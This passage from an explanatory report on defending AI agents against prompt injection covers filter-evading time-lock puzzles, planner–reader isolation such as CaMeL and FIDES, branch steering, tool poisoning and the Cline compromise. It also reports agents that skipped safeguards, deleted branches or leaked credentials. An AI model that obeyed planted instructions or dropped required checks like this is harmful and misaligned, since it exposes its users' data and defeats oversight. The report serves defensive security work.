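where $p$ and $q$ are large primes and "mod" means the remainder after division. Anyone who knows only $n$ has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in a row. The attacker knows $p$ and $q$, and can first reduce the exponent to $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$. With the toy values $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent $e$ is $1024 \bmod 60 = 4$. The attacker gets the answer, 16, by computing $2^4$, while everyone else needs ten squarings.

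The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker uses the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction.
2. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose each word, but the attacker substitutes the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, which look random.
3. The target model works backwards from the words to recover the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

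An attacker can hide a harmful message in a puzzle that a filter doesn't have time to solve if it runs much faster than the target model. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't necessarily help, since the hidden message can survive some kinds of editing.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals when it runs. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues design the target model to unpack such messages, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that some models have no fast and complete prompt filter, but they don't show this for any model in use. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says researchers have proven that guardrails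 will always be vulnerable. It is sounder on the practical point that a guard model usually has to be faster, and so less capable, than the model it protects. Attackers can therefore hide instructions in puzzles or role-play that only the stronger model can follow.

An operator could make the filter as capable as the model, but every request would cost more and take longer. Ball and colleagues add that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy. They also describe models that share a secret key with the attacker, in which case no practical filter can catch the attacker's prompts, however capable it is.

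The theorem on prompts also doesn't cover a filter like auto mode's action classifier, which judges actions without reading the attacker's text. Ball and colleagues separately show that a filter on a model's output can fail even when it has more computing power than the model, but this result concerns outputs whose harm is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, ordinary code can check whether the mail assistant is about to write to an unknown address, but nobody has a simple test for a misleading summary.

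These results also concern whether a filter can catch every attack, so they don't contradict the browser test, in which auto mode stopped nearly every attack. Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks but can't make an insecure application safe.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Checking each output separately isn't enough, because a user could request harmless-looking parts of ransomware in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. The strictest measure they discuss is to let the model return only outputs from a pre-approved list. This would prevent the mail assistant from sending anything unexpected, but it could no longer write its own replies.

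## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Training and filtering are meant to keep the model from being fooled. Designers can instead assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and build the system so that a fooled model can't decide what the system does next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The mail assistant breaks this rule because the same model reads the incoming email and decides what to send.

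### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model, or reader, processes that text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

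Suppose the finance manager asks for a summary of her latest email:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `VAR1`.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text and runs the reader.
3. The controller stores the summary as `VAR2` and tells the planner only that it is ready.
4. The planner writes "Your latest email, summarised: `VAR2`", and the controller fills in the text on the manager's screen.

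If the email contains an instruction to forward contracts, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't send anything. The controller may pass the reader's answer to the planner only when it can check the answer completely, for example when the answer must be one of a few fixed categories.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". The summary can still trick the manager, perhaps by asking her to paste some scrambled text into a website. The system is also complicated to build, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the planner can undo the protection. A formula from Alpay and Alpay shows how much such a mistake matters. If outside text reaches the planner in a share $q$ of runs, and attacks succeed with probability $p_{\text{open}}$ in those runs and $p_{\text{closed}}$ in the others, the overall risk is

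$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}.$$

Suppose a bug lets untrusted text reach the planner in 2% of runs ($q = 0.02$), the planner obeys that text half the time, and attacks otherwise never work. Then 1% of attacks succeed. An attacker who learns what triggers the bug can push $q$ towards 1 and the success rate towards 50%.

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim tested a simple version of the split. Their agent held a secret token that it was allowed to send only to one trusted host, and its task was to summarise a web page written by an attacker. GPT-4o ignored every openly worded request for the token. But it leaked the token in all 20 attempts on a page that presented it as part of an "integrity signature", and in all 20 on a page that presented it as a configuration setting. Rahman and Kim then used eight such pages to compare defences on a smaller model,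 Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Attempts that leaked the token |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for the page | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows are too close to the normal variation between runs to show that SecAlign made things worse. SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts at a standard injection in the same software, so its training apparently didn't extend to leaks disguised as routine steps.

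The finding of zero leaks in 80 attempts follows largely from the design, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge, because the reader saw the page but never held the token. The planner did hold the token, and they consider its single slip in 100 runs more informative than the zeros. The agent still produced a usable summary in 9 of 10 runs on harmless pages, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The task was also easy for this design because it had a single step and the plan didn't depend on the page.

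### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified a weakness in the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps, but the reader has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the reader return a different address, and the planner will send the document there.

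*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the CaMeL system closes this gap. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and derived values inherit these labels. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

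Suppose the finance manager writes: "Send our latest contract with Harlow Paper to their auditor. Her address is in the email she sent me today." The planner might produce this program:

```python
mail = read_inbox(date="today")
address = ask_reader("Find the auditor's address in [mail]",
                     output=EmailAddress)
contract = search_files("latest contract with Harlow Paper")
send_mail(to=address, subject="Contract", attachment=contract)
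```

The planner finishes writing before the software opens the inbox. That morning an attacker has sent an email saying that the auditor has a new address, which belongs to the attacker, and that the assistant should also forward all password-reset links there. The second demand achieves nothing, because no line of the program forwards links and the reader can't add one. The first demand works on the reader, which returns the attacker's address in the correct format. The interpreter now holds these values:

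| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | Anyone who can email the manager | The manager |
| `address` | The same, because it comes from `mail` | The manager |
| `contract` | Company files | The manager and the legal department |

Suppose the policy for `send_mail` requires that the recipient is trusted and has permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both conditions, so the interpreter stops the call and prompts the manager for approval.

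The same thing would happen without an attack if the reader returned the auditor's real address, since that also came from the inbox. The policy checks where a value came from but can't check whether it is correct. The manager could make the recipient trusted by typing the address into her request, but the company would still have to decide whether her request also entitles an outsider to read the contract.

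### What the guarantee covers

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls the basic guarantee control-flow integrity. Only the planner determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, and it never sees outside text, so no wording in an email can add a step to the program. This holds even if the reader treats everything it reads as true, as long as the controlling software works correctly and the user's request doesn't contain an attacker's text.

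The guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through those steps. An attacker can still make the reader write an empty summary of an important email, or report a false bank account number that the manager then pays by hand. CaMeL's policies limit what such values can do in a tool call, but this protection depends on how well the policies are written. In the Harlow example, an attacker who supplied the address of a colleague in the legal department might satisfy both conditions and get the contract sent to the wrong person.

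The CaMeL paper itself says prompt injection is "not fully solved". Users have to specify and maintain security policies, and approval fatigue remains a problem. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. He still considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, and hopes good default policies can spare users most of this work.

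Separating the reader from the planner also has a privacy benefit. Reading is easier than planning, so a company could run a small reader on its own computers and rent a stronger planner. The planner's provider would then receive the manager's request but none of her mail.

### Microsoft's labels

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* treats CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as two implementations of the same two-model pattern. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while the FIDES planner chooses one action at a time. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) build FIDES on information-flow control, an older technique that tracks labels on data as a program combines it.

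FIDES has two kinds of label. An integrity label is either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a piece of data. Someone may read a combination only if they may read every part, so the software takes the intersection of the lists. If a contract is open to the manager, the director and the lawyers, and a salary file to the manager, the director and HR, a text based on both has the label

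$$\{\text{manager, director, lawyers}\} \cap \{\text{manager, director, HR}\} = \{\text{manager, director}\}.$$

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows data with permitted readers $S$ to go to recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq S$. A company can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message. Without this exception, the assistant could never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

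Once an ordinary agent with these policies reads an email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted and it can't make any more consequential calls. To avoid this, FIDES hides a tool result in a variable whenever showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can still see the parts that don't need hiding, which may help it choose the next step.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden text. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of her three latest emails requests a meeting. The reader checks the emails for a request, and the software restricts its answer to true or false. The planner receives only this one bit and continues if it is true. The reader then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents. An attacker could make the reader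 wrongly answer true and create a fake meeting, but a single bit can't carry an instruction to do something else.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that the agent doesn't directly send secret data where it shouldn't go. The agent's choice of actions can still reveal something about that data. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget has money left, the supplier learns something about the budget from whether an email arrives. Preventing this would mean blocking nearly every outwardly visible call after the agent reads anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

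### Results on AgentDojo

Most published comparisons of these designs use the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. A test pairs a user task with an attacker goal by placing an injection in data the agent will read. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

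With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with its policies on. The zero depends partly on how Costa and colleagues set up and scored the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to decide in advance which fields an attacker might reach. They also didn't count actions the policy allowed, or injections that only changed the wording of a text.

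The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. But averaged over the four environments, FIDES completes 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84%, a difference that matters to a company deciding whether to add protection. A stronger model narrows the gap, because many failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

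The CaMeL paper says its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. But Rahman and Kim note that the measured loss of usefulness is substantially larger on tasks whose steps depend on content than in their own simple test.

### A choice of patterns

CaMeL and FIDES aim to protect agents that handle many kinds of request. A simpler design may be enough for narrower jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six design patterns and apply them to ten kinds of application.

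| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Through outside data, nothing |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the arguments of planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer | Get their own document misclassified |
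| Two models | The planner handles outside text only by variable name | Falsify what the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, within any policy limits |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence which action the model takes first |

Map-reduce would suit a request to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. An isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and other software collects the files marked "yes". An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by submitting a fake invoice. Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

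For an assistant that handles mail and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend fixed plans, programs or the two-model pattern. They think the order of the assistant's actions is very unlikely to depend on untrusted data. But one of their examples shows that an attacker could steal data without changing that order. A user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. The plan is to read the email, search the mailbox and send an answer. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant search for something more sensitive and encode the result in invisible characters in the reply. All three steps would match the plan, and even a careful user who checked the draft might miss the theft.

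### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that works through a screen is harder to isolate from untrusted text. A tool such as `send_mail` has a clear meaning and named arguments, so a policy can check each call. A click at certain coordinates could open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. These agents also normally look at the screen before every step, but the planner must not see it because it may contain untrusted text.

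Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. In their version, CaMeL-NOVA, a reader describes the current screen, a second step checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. This makes the plans much longer, with an average of 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

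The team tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that isolation improved the results of a small model, UI-TARS, by up to 19%, from 24.4% of tasks completed without CaMeL-NOVA to 29.0% with it. But the 29.0% figure counts a task as complete if any of three attempts worked. With a single attempt, the isolated model completed 22.0% of the same tasks, slightly fewer than the unprotected model. The loss was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 109 scored tasks it had completed without isolation, the isolated version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five, though an operator would need some way to tell which of the five had worked.

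CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it reran the planner with the full history at every step.

Preparing branches in advance allows a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Nearly every plan for a browser includes a step that closes cookie banners. An attacker can draw a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, so that the reader reports a banner and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. The advertisement doesn't have to contain any instructions, and the agent never leaves its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch this by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by asking a second model to confirm what the reader saw, but their attacks got past both checks.

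Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, propose a remedy called COBRA. Before the run starts, the planner limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may use and what values it may send. Other software then checks the web request that a click produces, not the click itself. A request to approve a loan, for instance, names the operation and the loan, so the software can compare it with the current branch's limits. This detailed check requires an approved description of the site's operations. Without one, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts.

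On a new benchmark of 101 tasks, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary screen agent, 89.5% against a plain two-model agent, and 0% against COBRA. COBRA also kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance on harmless tasks, though that agent may already complete fewer tasks than an unprotected one. An attack counts as successful only if it breaks the limits in force, so the 0% success rate doesn't show that the planner always chose the right limits. The tests also assume that attackers can't adapt to the plan, whereas Foerster and colleagues had assumed a stronger attacker who can roughly predict it. COBRA's web checks don't cover actions that produce no web request, such as changing a local file.

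### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

These designs work best when the planner can decide what to do without reading anything. Costa and colleagues define this condition precisely. Let $D$ be the set of possible contents of the mailbox and files, and let $A(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the contents are $d$. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} A(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

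which means that at least one sequence works whatever the mailbox and files contain. "Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to my deputy" meets this condition, because the assistant can follow the same steps every time. "Do the tasks on my to-do list that are due today" doesn't, because the list determines the steps.

In AgentDojo, 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks depend on data in this way, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these on purpose, because an untrusted file would otherwise determine where money goes. Each blocked task counts as a failure in the benchmark score, although some users would prefer a blocked task to an unsupervised payment.

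Labels alone can't resolve such cases. A label can record who wrote an instruction, but the agent would still need to know whether the user wants it followed.

Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that screen tasks often depend less on data than they appear to. They expect stronger planners to plan for more situations, and their results varied widely with the planner. GPT-5 completed 12 of 17 test tasks, more than any of the eight other planners. But even a better planner has no access to the contents of an unread email, so it can only prepare more branches, and the number of branches grows exponentially when requests are vague. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences rely on current language models.

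The manager who wants routine mail answered during her flight falls between these cases. The company could write a short menu of responses, such as confirming that an invoice has arrived, proposing a meeting time or leaving the email for her. The reader would choose an item for each email, and the planner would run a prepared program for that item. A hostile email could make the reader choose the wrong item, but it couldn't add an item to the menu. Adding an item that sends a file the sender asks for would cover more of her mail, but a stranger could then use it to get files too.

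## Limiting what tools can do

Even when a model chooses from a menu of prepared responses, the harm an attacker can do depends on what those responses allow. Least privilege limits that harm by giving each tool only the access its task needs, and ordinary code enforces those limits when the model makes a call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes this as separating the action a model proposes from the action the surrounding software authorises.

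These limits also help when there is no attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents that took too much initiative. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Better detection of injected text would not have prevented any of these mistakes.

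### Removing and narrowing tools

The simplest control is to remove a tool. If the finance manager wants only a summary of her mail, the software can start the session without the functions for sending mail and opening links. It should choose the tools based on her request, before the assistant opens any mail. Otherwise, an attacker could use a planted email to request the tools that were left out.

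If a task needs a tool, the company can restrict the arguments the tool accepts. `send_mail(to, subject, body, attachments)` accepts any recipient and any file. A replacement, `reply(message_id, body)`, can only answer the original sender and can't attach anything. With this replacement, a stranger's email could no longer make the assistant send a payment order to the accounts department. But the reply goes to the stranger, so the email could still make the assistant paste part of a contract into it. A stricter function, `acknowledge(message_id, template)`, which sends one of three fixed texts, would prevent this but couldn't answer a sender's question.

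File access can also be limited. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The software has to resolve each path to its actual location before checking whether access is allowed, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

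The timing of the check matters too. ASD's ACSC warns that if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Detour Is the Danger* that an agent can also drop a safeguard without an attacker's involvement. They gave agents tasks with a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made that step fail. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent continued without the protection. They then added software that checked the requirement immediately before each sensitive action. There were no violations in the 576 runs with the check and 97 in the 288 runs without it. The check can enforce only requirements that someone has written down.

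### Credentials for one user and one task

A tool reaches a mailbox or file store with a credential, such as a password or a token. Companies often give an agent one permanent credential with broad access, and anyone who steals it can use it until someone revokes it. A safer system issues a short-lived token for each task. Its permissions are those that the user, the agent and the task have in common:

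$$P_{\text{token}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}.$$

Suppose the manager is allowed to open contracts but not colleagues' salary records, and the agent is allowed to read mail and files. If the task is to find a contract, the token gives the agent access only to the contracts folder.

Developers can keep the real credential out of the agent's reach. In the web version of Claude Code, programs in the agent's sandbox hold only a limited credential. When the agent uploads code, a separate program checks that the upload goes to the right branch, then adds the real token and passes the request to GitHub. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the agent a token for one session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

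Anthropic describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine set-up work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One step asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a filter that compares actions with the user's request had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have worked.

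Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do later, but they don't stop an attack while the task is running. If a token lasts ten minutes, an agent following instructions injected through an email can misuse it within seconds.

### Spending and rate limits

An action that is harmless once can do damage when repeated many times, as with the email worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated. If software limits the assistant to $r$ messages an hour and the company takes $t$ hours to notice a problem, the assistant can send at most $rt$ messages in that time. With a limit of 20 messages an hour and a delay of three hours, the maximum is 60. Payments need a limit on the total as well as on each transfer, because an attacker can split a large sum into small ones.

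An attacker can also run up the bill for the model. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a compromised service whose error messages kept coding agents retrying. The agents used over 2,000 times as many tokens as on the same tasks without the attack. At that rate, a task that normally costs five cents would cost more than $100. A cap on tokens per task would end the loop. But with a daily cap, an attacker could use up the manager's allowance and leave her without an assistant.

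### Sandboxes for files and network

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a process can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code. Commands can change files only inside the current project folder, and they can connect to the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. The same limits apply to any program a command starts.

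Anthropic considers limits on both network and file access necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the keys it can read. If only the network were limited, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file tools, connected tool servers, or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. A company can instead run the whole agent inside a stricter boundary, but data the agent can read can still leak through any permitted connection.

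Cowork's first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could reach only the folders the user had chosen. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent runs inside it. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from inspecting the agent. Administrators can retrieve the agent's logs afterwards, but that doesn't replace live monitoring.

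The mail assistant runs no commands, but its software has to open attachments. A malicious file could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, so that program should run in a sandbox with no network access and no login credentials.

### Human approval and its limits

The last control is to require a person's approval before the agent acts. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely, but asked the user before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests.

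That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve most requests if most were harmless. But Anthropic says that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, a pattern called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval can reflect pressure to deliver work on time.

Sandboxing was Anthropic's first remedy. An agent inside the sandbox can run most commands without permission, and Claude Code asks the user only when the agent tries to reach outside it. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't show whether people judge the remaining prompts more carefully, or whether fewer harmful actions get through.

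People also approve actions they shouldn't when they have seen only a few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, and 7 of them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action allowed these 7 actions 40.3% of the time. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

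Yan also tested two ways of asking users for permission less often. In one group, a model approved routine actions and referred ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants allowed 46.1% of the excessive actions, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made them more careful. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, and 60.4% of the excessive actions went through. This group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. No real money or data was at stake, and some of the actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, may have seemed helpful.

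*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that having people review every action can be less safe than having them review fewer. Yan's sessions were too short to test this properly.

Many approval prompts also don't contain the information a user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a script's name but not what the script would do. An accurate prompt can still mislead if the requested action is harmless by itself but completes a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences.

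A user's refusal may not stop an agent, because agents often try another route. If a user approves 40% of harmful requests and the agent makes three attempts, the chance that the user approves at least one is $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$, assuming independent decisions. A refusal should therefore block the outcome, such as sending a particular file outside the company, and not just one tool call.

A person still needs to approve some actions, including paying a new supplier, changing bank details, sending an internal document to a new outside address, deleting something permanently, publishing, and giving the agent more access. These actions are hard to undo, and the user often has information that the software lacks. Anthropic says its automatic action classifier is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. CyberScoop reports that ASD's ACSC and its partners advise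 system designers to decide in advance which actions need approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent.

Developers can make other actions reversible instead. The mail assistant could move messages to a recoverable folder, or hold routine replies for ten minutes so the manager can cancel them.

The approval screen should show facts that ordinary code has collected, such as the full recipient address, the attachments and whether the manager has written to that address before. It should leave out the model's explanation, which auto mode also withholds from its classifier. The person approving also has to understand the request. The manager can judge whether a supplier should receive a contract, but not whether a line of code is safe, so Anthropic gave Cowork's office users a fixed boundary instead of asking them to approve commands.

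### The mail assistant before and after

For the finance manager's assistant, these controls could lead to the following changes.

| Permission | Before | After | Attacks and mistakes it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | A permanent key that can read and change every mailbox | A short-lived token that can only read the manager's mail | Deleting mail, reading colleagues' mail, reusing a stolen key later |
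| Search files | Every file the assistant's account can open | Files that the manager may open and the task needs | The accidental salary leak, theft of unrelated files |
| Open links | Any address | Removed while the assistant handles mail | Sending data out inside a web address, triggering actions on websites |
| Send mail | Any recipient and attachment, without approval | Drafts only, which the manager sends after checking the recipient and attachments | Unseen payment orders, forwarded contracts |
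| Volume | No limit | A cap on drafts and tokens per task | Floods of drafts, runaway bills |
| Open attachments | In the program that holds the login | In a sandbox with no login or network access | Theft of the login by a malicious file |

None of these changes prevents a misleading summary, and the manager could still miss confidential details in a draft to a real supplier. If she wants routine mail answered during her flight, the company has to restore some of the agent's ability to send mail, perhaps by allowing the fixed acknowledgements.

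### When the tool is the attack

The examples so far have assumed trustworthy tools, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to add tools written by strangers. An application such as the mail assistant connects to an MCP server and requests its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. The application usually adds this information to the model's context so that the model can choose a tool, then forwards the model's tool calls to the server.

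The descriptions are therefore another source of outside text. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in one of them. Suppose the company installs a calendar tool, and the attacker has written in its description that every outgoing message must also go to an archive address. The model might then send copies there when it uses the ordinary mail function, even if it never calls the calendar tool. The manager would probably never read the description.

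Yan notes that no central authority verifies that a tool does what its description claims. ASD's ACSC warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools. It recommends an approved list of tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

Software that sorts tools by their descriptions makes mistakes even when the descriptions are honest. Yan had a model label 120 tools by what they could do, such as deleting or spending. A rule that used these labels to block one kind of action completely missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

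Other add-ons carry similar risks. A skill is a reusable package of instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. A downloaded software project can also contain settings for the agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a project's settings file, and it ran as soon as a developer opened the project. Claude Code now waits to read such settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

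Approval can also go out of date. A company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and keep the approved version, but the owner of a remote tool can change what it does at any time. The company can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and suspend the tool when the description changes, but this won't detect a change in behaviour if the description stays the same. Anthropic advises testing unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

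A legitimate tool can also return malicious instructions. Fu and colleagues placed the same malicious instructions in three places and tested an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini. It followed them 8.9% of the time when they were in a file, 35.6% in a log, and 93.3% when a service returned them as an error message in response to the agent's request. Error messages often explain how to fix a problem, which may be why the agent followed them so often. The attacks also worked in 61.3% of trials on OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code, although the attacker has to control a service that the agent is already using.

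### The Cline compromise

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, probably by exploiting a flaw that began with an AI agent that sorted bug reports. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account, and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan) gives the account of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to read each new issue, a public report that anyone with a GitHub account can file. The software copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. The agent could run shell commands, so a title with hidden instructions could make it run an attacker's code. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the late-2025 injection competition, but it still ran the code in every attempt Khan made on a copy of the project.

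Cline's developers had limited the agent's GitHub login so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. But the agent's job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Code running in the agent's job could replace files in the cache, and the publishing job would then load them. The publishing job held tokens for three software marketplaces, which could also be used to publish the official releases.

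Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up several times, but Cline didn't fix it. He later noticed failures in the publishing job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like signs of a poisoned cache. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline tokens. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

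On 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE had studied. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

Rizwan describes the damage as low, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and nobody took user data. But people who installed the update got OpenClaw without asking for it, and OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the release as a malicious package. Cline's editor extension, which had about 5 million installations, was not affected, though Khan believes an attacker could have used the same flaw to send malware to its users. The agent was the most obvious way to get the token, but neither account proves that the person who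 published version 2.3.0 got it that way.

Several of the controls above could have stopped this attack. Without shell access, the agent could still have read and answered issues, but a planted title could not have made it run code. A short-lived token stolen in early February would have expired before the 17th. Cline required a maintainer's approval for official releases, but only in its own release process, so anyone with the token could publish directly to npm.

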